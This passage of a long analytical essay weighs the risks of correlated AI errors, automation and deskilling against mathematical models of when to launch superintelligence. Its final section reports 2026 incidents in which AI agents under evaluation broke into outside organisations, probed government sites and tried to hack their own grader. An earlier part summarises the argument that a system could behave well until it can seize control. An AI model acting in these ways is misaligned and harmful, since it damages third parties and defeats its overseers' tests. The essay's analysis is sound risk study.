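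Voting therefore helps less than it would among independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but that answer was often outvoted.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All of them failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs predicted. That is a small number of problems, and mistakes in the answer key could have produced the same result. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in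 clinical large language models* (2026) found that when three models answered medical questions together, many of their high-risk errors were unanimous, so disagreement between the models would not have alerted a doctor to them.

Correlated error matters more for machines because a few models serve millions of people. Suppose each of a thousand hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a new disease. If they judge independently, about ten will get it wrong, and the others can warn them. If they all follow one model with the same chance of error, there is a 1 per cent chance that all thousand will get it wrong. The expected number of mistaken hospitals is ten in both cases, but a nationwide failure is likely enough to worry about only with the shared model.

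One advantage of a shared model is that the developer may be able to correct an error for every user at once, while retraining thousands of doctors takes years. But someone has to notice the error first, and people may notice fewer errors if they stop doing the work themselves.

### The skills people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how automation changes people's work in factories and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that designers don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and if they seldom run the process themselves, they lose the skills they will need in an emergency.

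Bainbridge added that early automated plants could be misleadingly safe because their supervisors had learned the work by hand, which later supervisors would not have done. Supervisors get less practice as machines become more reliable, so the best automatic systems may need the most spending on human training.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her description. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. All 228 people on board died.

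Doctors may lose skill in a similar way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

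The Polish study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload might have changed as well. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. Loss of skill alone would not obviously explain that. In randomised trials, AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas while it is switched on. The Polish result therefore raises a concern about what might happen when the AI is unavailable, but it does not show that patients are worse off overall.

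Predictions about society as a whole go well beyond this evidence, since nobody has yet measured a loss of skill across a whole profession, let alone a country. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. The futurist Roger Spitz (2026) fears that people will hand over decisions until they can no longer make them well.

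### People and machines together

A common proposal for catching machines' mistakes is to keep a person in charge. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on how well this works. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. People who are worse than the machine at a task are presumably also worse at telling when to overrule it.

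Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar in an experiment with fifty American doctors. They gave half the doctors GPT-4 along with their usual reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for reasoning about written cases, barely above the 74 per cent of those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had already chosen the relevant facts for each case, and a doctor with a real patient has to find them.

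How people use the tool also matters. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a system that reviews a clinician's decisions in the background and warns of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025) examined almost 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They found no clear difference in how patients fared. Since clinicians make their own decisions first, the system should also keep them in practice, although the study didn't test that.

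### Where machines have helped

Better detection can prevent harm. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists used AI to decide which breast scans needed a second reader and to mark suspicious areas. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read (Hernström et al., 2025). Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have become dangerous. The final results in 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

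Machines can save time in emergencies too. In a randomised trial at four Houston hospitals, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts the stroke team on their phones. Treatment to remove the clot began about eleven minutes sooner with the software. It could help without reading scans better than a specialist, because it checked them immediately, when a specialist might have been busy.

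AI can also find and repair the kind of hidden fault that caused the CrowdStrike crash. In August 2025 DARPA, an American defence research agency, held the final of a competition for automated systems that search software for security flaws. The organisers had planted 70 flaws. Together, the teams' systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, and they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average. Attackers can use similar systems, so the gain in safety depends on whether defenders repair a flaw before attackers can exploit it.

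### Faster than anyone can intervene

Speed can also make a system more dangerous. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the American regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

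High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases came to only about 200. Other traders' systems paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, which left even fewer buyers, and some shares briefly sold for a penny.

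The futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the fund's program caused. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that day. But each program could follow its rules correctly and still contribute to the crash.

Perrow's theory predicts accidents like this in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, Matthijs Maas (2018) argued that AI is prone to them too. Developers cannot fully trace how a large model reaches its answers, and models that act on each other's output can interact in ways nobody planned. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that similar models may react the same way to the same news, pass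 on shared errors and fail to catch each other's mistakes. Even if a bank bought its trading system and its risk monitor from different companies, both could misread the same event.

Whether AI tightens coupling depends on how fast trouble spreads and how fast people or machines can stop it. The Iberian blackout spread in seconds, but operators had to switch Spain's shunt reactors by hand, so faster automatic control might have helped. In the flash crash, automation made the trouble spread faster, and the remedy was to pause trading. Since then, American regulators have required short trading halts when a share price moves too far too quickly. Halts work in markets because traders can wait five seconds or five minutes without much harm, but a power grid has to keep supplying electricity while its operators decide what to do.

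AI forecasting may bring similar risks to markets. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic says some customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and that this is probably having a small effect. If many traders relied on forecasts with highly correlated errors, they might all try to sell at once. This is only a projection so far. Spiro looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasts on Metaculus and found none, although his sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

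## The case for building machine intelligence sooner

Today's machines make mistakes, and different machines often make the same ones. Most people who want to hurry accept this, because their argument is about a future superintelligence that is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. Until such a machine exists, people must face nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and whatever they invent next with only the abilities they have now. Waiting therefore carries its own risk, which accumulates every year.

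An aligned superintelligence could foresee more than people can. The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked one reaction, and a machine that checked every isotope would probably have found it. A superintelligence could also help rival states cooperate, for instance by designing inspections that detect cheating without revealing other military secrets. It could defend people directly by recognising a new virus from the first few patients and designing a vaccine within days.

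Such a machine would also help against many dangers at once, whereas a nuclear treaty does nothing about pandemics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls for wider preparation, but it anticipates the objection that if people can use an aligned superintelligence to solve their other problems, alignment is the only one they need to prepare for now.

### Governments that nobody can understand

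In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) bases the case for machine intelligence on cognitive limits. Laws and institutions keep getting more complex, while the amount of information a person can handle hardly changes. The American tariff schedule, for example, is 4,334 pages long. People cope by simplifying, by falling back on biases, or by relying on automated systems they don't understand. Specialists leave gaps between their fields, and consultants have the same limits as the officials who hire them. Rules meant to reduce bias add complexity, which makes people rely on their biases even more.

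Atreides wants governments to take advice from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could give each problem as much thought as it needed, while people still made the decisions. Such systems could, for instance, find and close loopholes in a tax code and share what they learned with systems in other countries. Atreides recommends introducing them in waves, because many governments might collapse if ten times as many people suddenly learned to exploit existing loopholes. Atreides expects humanity to go extinct without AGI, and concludes that a good chance of survival with it is better.

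That conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. Atreides shows that governments are often inefficient, but does not estimate how likely this is to end in extinction, and leaves most of the risks of AGI to other papers. Atreides also has a stake in the conclusion, because the author's laboratory is preparing such systems.

One of the paper's examples suggests that decision-makers sometimes ignore information they already have, which is a different problem and one that a cleverer adviser might not solve. Since 1922, American states have shared out 15 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River, more than it usually carries. In *Science Be Dammed* (2019), Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue that the negotiators ignored lower estimates they had because a higher figure made a deal easier.

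In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he would be "very worried about society today" if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He doubted that people would act together on climate change quickly enough, and expected the solution to come from technology, such as new kinds of energy. If clean energy costs less than coal, people will switch to it without a treaty.

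But the same weakness makes AI itself more dangerous. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that Hassabis said two months earlier that racing makes AI harder to keep safe. He added that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do". A superintelligence might make some later agreements unnecessary, but people would need to agree on rules for AI before they built one.

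### A model of when to launch

A small mathematical model shows what the decision depends on. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits it to Binder (2021). Suppose that without superintelligence there is a constant yearly hazard rate of extinction, *h*. People can launch a superintelligence at any time *t*. With probability *p*(*t*) it is misaligned and everyone dies, and otherwise humanity is permanently safe. The chance of reaching safety is then

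S(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

The first part is the chance of surviving until the launch, which falls as people wait. The second is the chance that the launch succeeds, which rises if safety research makes progress. Waiting slightly longer reduces the transition risk at a rate of −*p*′, the speed at which *p* is falling. The cost is *h*(1 − *p*), the rate at which people lose a launch that would have succeeded because something else kills them first. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

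−*p*′ = *h*(1 − *p*)

As long as the left side is larger, people should wait.

Suppose *p* starts at 20 per cent and falls at a continuous rate *r* of 10 per cent a year, so that −*p*′ = *rp*. Putting this into the condition gives the risk at which people should launch:

*p*\* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

If *h* is 0.1 per cent a year, *p*\* is about 1 per cent. The wait is ln(20/0.99)/0.1, or about 30 years. The answer changes greatly with the two rates:

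| Hazard rate per year | Yearly fall in *p* | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 72 years | 5% | 89% |
| 1% | 2% | None | 20% | 80% |

Slower safety progress lengthens the wait at the lower hazard rate but eliminates it at the higher one. In the last row, another year of research would reduce the transition risk by about 0.4 percentage points, but the delay would add about 0.8 points of risk. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent, the delay adds only about 0.08 points, so even slow research is worth waiting for.

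The forecasts of extinction and existential catastrophe described earlier ranged from about 0.01 to 0.18 per cent a year. They include the danger from AI, which this model counts in *p*, so *h* should be lower than these figures. If those forecasts are roughly right, the rows with long waits are more realistic.

Misjudging the hazard in either direction lowers the chance of reaching safety. If people wait 30 years because they think the hazard is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, their chance is 73 per cent instead of 84. If they launch after 8 years because they think it is 1 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent, their chance is 90 per cent instead of 96.

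In the model, giving up superintelligence for good is the best choice only if building it is certain to end in disaster. With a constant hazard rate above zero, a civilisation that waits forever is sure to be destroyed, so building superintelligence eventually becomes the better choice, even if the chance of safety is poor.

### What human limits change

Cognitive limits probably affect all the numbers in the model. People who overlook warnings and misread their rivals raise *h*, which is a reason to launch sooner. But the same people design and test the superintelligence, so their mistakes raise the initial value of *p*, which is a reason to wait longer. They may also make slower progress on safety, which lowers *r* and can be a reason to launch either sooner or later.

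Suppose the first row of the table, with its 30-year wait, describes fairly competent people. Two critics think people are less competent than that, so both start *p* at 40 per cent and expect it to fall by only 5 per cent a year. One thinks human limits also double the hazard rate, to 0.2 per cent, which raises the best wait to 47 years. The other thinks they raise the hazard rate tenfold, to 1 per cent, which lowers the best wait to about 18 years. The critics have the same low opinion of the people building the machine and disagree only about how dangerous people are everywhere else, so believing that human minds are too limited is not enough to determine how long to wait.

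Rivalry can lead to an earlier launch even if nobody misjudges the risks. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent when the yearly hazard to humanity is 0.1 per cent. If the transition risk fell by 10 per cent a year, that government would launch once it reached 9 per cent. Humanity would do better to wait until it reached 1 per cent, but everyone would bear the risk of the earlier launch.

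### Passing through danger faster

In the launch model, the background hazard stays the same until superintelligence arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead let it depend on technology in general. Some levels of technology are more dangerous than others, perhaps because people can make new viruses but can't yet stop them. If *δ*(*A*) is the hazard rate at technology level *A*, the total risk over all time is

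X = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Dividing by the speed gives the time people spend at each level, so faster progress means less exposure.

Suppose technology has to pass through 100 dangerous levels, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, before the hazard becomes negligible. At one level a year, the cumulative hazard X is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. At two levels a year, X is 0.002 × 100 ÷ 2 = 0.1, and the chance is 90 per cent. If the early levels are safer than the later ones, people living through the acceleration will see the yearly hazard rise sooner than it otherwise would. They may conclude that faster progress has made the world more dangerous, even though it has made long-term survival more likely.

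If the hazard rate never falls far enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain, and in this model acceleration cannot make matters worse. Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice because it leaves people at the same dangerous level for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would again have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the standoffs that followed.

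This reason to hurry doesn't depend on superintelligence or on whether people are clever. But it assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, including the things that protect people.

### When safety improves at its own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the hazard rate is the state of technology, *A*, multiplied by a factor *x*, which falls as policies and safety tools improve. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, and *x* falls as (1 + *t*)^(−2), however fast technology grows. If the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year, the total risk is

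X = 0.01 × ∫ (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2) d*t*, from 0 to infinity

With slow growth, *k* = 0.5, the integral of (1 + *t*)^(−1.5) is 2. X is then 0.02, and humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. With faster growth, *k* = 1.5, the integral of (1 + *t*)^(−0.5) up to time *T* is

2 × (√(1 + *T*) − 1)

which grows without limit. The chance of catastrophe is about 17 per cent in the first century and 86 per cent over ten thousand years, and in the long run it is certain. The change happens at *k* = 1, where technology begins to grow too fast for the improvements in safety to keep the total risk finite.

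This counterexample matters a great deal if the argument from cognitive limits is right. Doubling the speed of computers does not let diplomats build trust twice as fast, and a regulator may need years of accidents to learn how a new industry fails. If people's slowness holds safety back, speeding up technology alone leaves safety further behind. AI might speed up safety work too, but it would have to do so enough to keep pace with the dangers.

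The main result also does not cover speeding up one technology on its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Building AI faster while courts, treaties and biological defences develop as before is very different from the balanced acceleration they analyse.

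### The planner who sees the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the counterexample is usually too pessimistic, because richer societies choose to spend more on safety. In their next model, a planner decides what share *x* of possible consumption to allow. Consumption is *Ax*, where *A* is the level of technology, and the hazard rate is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, a fourfold increase in *A* makes the hazard four times as high when *x* stays the same. The planner can cancel that increase by halving *x*, and people still consume twice as much as before.

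As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If this effect is strong enough, the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises at first and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth brings the safe, rich period closer. It also makes the planner more careful beforehand, because there is a better future to lose.

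The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. According to Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, he objected that the worst risks may come from technology rather than consumption, that spending more may not reduce them enough, and that real societies may not behave in the best way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model answers his criticism. The hazard does depend on technology in the new model, but it still relies on a planner who acts well.

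That last assumption is awkward for anyone who wants to hurry because of human cognitive limits. The planner knows the hazard rate, understands how much each precaution would reduce it, and takes the right precautions. Human limits would not be much of a threat to civilisation if people could do all this, and if they can't, hurrying may bring them to the dangerous levels of technology sooner without their ever taking the precautions that were supposed to follow.

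Transition risk complicates the case further. Ten risky experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world, give a total risk of 9.6 per cent whether people run them over ten years or fifty. Acceleration then changes the total only if it changes how carefully people run each experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if hurrying is dangerous, and Hassabis's remark about racing suggests that it is.

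### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a different reason to hurry. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old in a rich country, their yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 per cent, and they would live another 1,400 years or so. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

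(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets safety improve while people wait. If *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ is the present death rate and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, the best wait is

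*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

With the same 20 per cent risk falling at 10 per cent a year, the answer is about three and a half months, compared with 30 years in the earlier model.

The two models use the same formula. Setting *m*₁ to zero and *m*₀ to the yearly hazard of extinction turns Bostrom's version into Binder's. Their results differ almost entirely because Binder's uses an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, while Bostrom's uses an ordinary death rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

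Bostrom's numbers therefore depend little on the fragility of civilisation. If the risk of launching today is 50 per cent, his formula gives a wait of about nine and a half years. Adding a 0.1 per cent yearly hazard of extinction, which a successful launch would remove, shortens the wait by only about four months. If that hazard were the only cause of death, the formula would give a wait of 39 years. It would give almost the same wait for a world with wise governments and no wars as for ours, as long as people there still grew old.

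Bostrom's case would also weaken if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. He says that if people could be confident of a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence.

### Fast at first, then a short pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have the finished system and can test it directly, instead of guessing from weaker ones. In his model, progress is very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers run out of easy problems.

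Time is therefore most valuable just after the system is built. For many of the risk levels he considers, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. It can even be worth rushing the earlier stage to reach this period sooner. In one case where building the system would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. Such tests expose very dangerous systems, but a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would have an 80 per cent chance of passing each one. Decision-makers eager to launch could easily mistake a pass for proof of safety.

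The plan also requires someone to stop when the system is most valuable. A company that is well ahead could use its lead to pause, but Bostrom says it is currently unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways they could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into the military. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in progress when it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

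### Whose lives count

Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive, which is the most obvious objection to it. Someone who gives much weight to future generations should care mainly about whether humanity survives, and for them the best wait in the example goes back from a few months to about 30 years. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work, and he showed in 2003 that their interests could justify very long delays. Most governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who may exist in a thousand years, so the restriction isn't absurd, but few people would be indifferent to the end of humanity.

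The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that the paper measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to a thousand. He didn't test this, and a healthy person of thirty might answer differently from someone with terminal cancer. Bostrom recognises that the old, the ill and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable.

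Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. A supporter of an early launch could reply that the people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. But a government that delays leaves them with a danger they already face, while a company that launches imposes a new one on everybody.

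The model's use of averages causes another problem. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die, as well as the chance that everyone does. The first model would therefore favour a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, because the average would be 56 years, which is more than 40. In his later versions, Bostrom gives extra years less weight when a life is already long. This favours more caution, but he still judges a launch mainly by adding up years of good life. These versions also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent tyranny, and assume that everyone would get the new medicine.

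People who repeat the result can easily leave out these restrictions. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, headed its summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" and added on the next line that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Neither line mentions that Bostrom counted only people now alive.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

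All the launch models require an estimate of how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development goes ahead at full speed. In that scenario, a laboratory that devoted all its computers to safety could halve the hazard every 2.9 months.

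Halving the risk takes about 7 or 35 years, depending on which of the table's rates is used. If the launch risk fell as fast as the hazard does in Gan's scenario, the best wait with a 20 per cent initial risk and a 0.1 per cent yearly hazard would be only about two years. In the models *p* falls with time, but in practice waiting lowers it only if the laboratory spends that time on safety research that works.

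Waiting also carries a risk that the simplest model leaves out. Gan notes that a pause stops the transition risk of building stronger systems while it lasts, but the state risk from existing systems continues, and may be large if they are already powerful when the pause begins.

Finally, a successful launch may not make humanity permanently safe, though Binder's model assumes it would. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could keep the risk extremely low for millions of years. If a superintelligence only halved a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent, the best wait before launch under Bostrom's formula would rise from 30 years to 37, because launching early would bring less benefit.

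## The case for caution from the same human limits

If people are too limited to run power grids and nuclear arsenals safely, they may also be too limited to build a superintelligence safely. They would have to choose its goals, test whether it had adopted them and decide when to let it act. Advocates of caution add that this job is harder than the ones people already get wrong, because people might be unable to correct a serious mistake.

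The environmental writer Richard Heinberg made a similar point in Resilience's *If You're Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* (2023). Some people hope that designers will give AI the wisdom humans lack, but Heinberg replied that the designers would first need that wisdom themselves, and that if they had it, they might refuse to build AI.

His reply goes a little too far, because programmers who play chess badly have written programs that beat every grandmaster. But they could tell whether a program was improving by counting its wins. Nobody has a similar test for wisdom, or for whether a machine will keep following instructions once it is able to ignore them, so the limits that matter most here are those on people's ability to check their own work.

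### Errors that affect large projects

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA staff how often they expected to lose a shuttle. Working engineers said about one flight in 100, while managers said about one in 100,000. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers could point to 24 successful flights before Challenger, but even if the engineers' estimate was right, there was a 79 per cent chance of such a run.

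People also underestimate how long their own work will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, which was longer than even the 49 days they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. An AI company that fixes a launch date and leaves the safety tests until last is likely to run out of time for them.

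*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist against such errors. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The checklist covers whether its writers have looked for evidence against their claim, compared their test methods with independent ones and consulted lesser-known experts. That should help a careful team, but if the writers complete the checklist themselves, they can overlook a flaw they already missed when writing the argument.

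### When failure is final

Engineers usually make up for poor foresight by building something, watching it fail and trying again. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that they could not do this with superintelligence, because many of the problems would appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous. A system might also behave well until it had a chance to take control. The essay compares testing such a system to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse high office.

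Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he agrees that today's methods need to improve but calls current models a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong. The disagreement depends largely on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If they do, developers can learn from small failures, but otherwise years of practice could leave them confident and unprepared.

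Small failures might even become rarer as the danger grows. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber who is bound to fall eventually. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher first, so she falls further. Similarly, a safety measure that delays an AI system's first failure could mean that the system is more powerful when it fails. This argument holds if failure is certain and gets worse with power, but it doesn't apply to measures that lower the chance of ever failing or limit the damage.

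### Why more developers mean more risk

Even if each developer is usually right, one mistaken developer could be enough to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If they all act on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, because only the most optimistic of them has to decide in favour. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, discusses the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

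Suppose ten developers have systems that are too dangerous to launch, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging its own system safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one launch is about 40 per cent. In general, with *n* developers and an error rate of *e*, it is

P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

Independent errors make a launch more likely here, because each developer is another chance for a mistake, even though such errors help a jury. If all ten developers relied on one test with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a launch would be only 5 per cent, although a wrong result might lead all ten to launch together.

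A rule that somebody else must agree would help a great deal:

| Developers who must judge the launch safe | Chance of a dangerous launch |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% |

Such a rule needn't block many safe launches. If each developer recognises a safe system 80 per cent of the time, at least three of the ten will almost always recognise it. Requiring all ten to agree would block a safe launch about 89 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the second and third developers run their own tests. If they read the first developer's report and trust it, their agreement adds little evidence that the system is safe.

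The unilateralist's curse applies to people who ignore what they could infer from others' behaviour. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, works out what more thoughtful people would do if each could publish a research paper that might be harmful. Each person's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others probably think it a bad idea. But if everyone stayed silent for that reason, nobody could infer the others' views from their silence. The solution is for each person who favours publishing to do so only some of the time. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, that probability should be about 15 per cent.

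By the post's formulas, this lowers the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper from 99 per cent to about 43 per cent, but it also creates an 18 per cent chance that nobody publishes a useful one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, whether the paper is harmful or useful, so people gain much more by talking to each other than by guessing what the others think.

Another objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. Scientists and reformers who ignored the majority have often done a lot of good. But when they were wrong, others could usually abandon the idea later, which might not be possible after someone launches a superintelligence.

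Real AI developers fit the model only roughly. They use similar tests, so their errors are less independent and the 40 per cent figure is too high. They also make money from launching and may fear that a rival will launch first. These pressures could raise each developer's error rate well above 5 per cent.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to do this, and according to Amodei, they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

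Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents that went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Staff at both companies had wrongly believed that a test was closed off from the outside world, and took days or months to find out and tell the public. Mistakes of this kind are to be expected if the case for caution is right, and these happened at companies that are among the best funded in the industry and talk the most about safety.

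OpenAI's response is evidence on the other side. The company let METR investigate the attack, and METR published its own account in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that month that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it paused in September for the second time in three months, after its agents had probed government websites. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

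Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, while smaller research projects continued.

People did notice their mistakes, invite outsiders in and give up some revenue, but all of this came after failures that did little lasting harm. OpenAI needed a second pause, which suggests that its first round of repairs was not enough. Amodei thinks a similar group of agents could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess about future systems, but if he is right, companies have only a short time to learn from failures that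 do little harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

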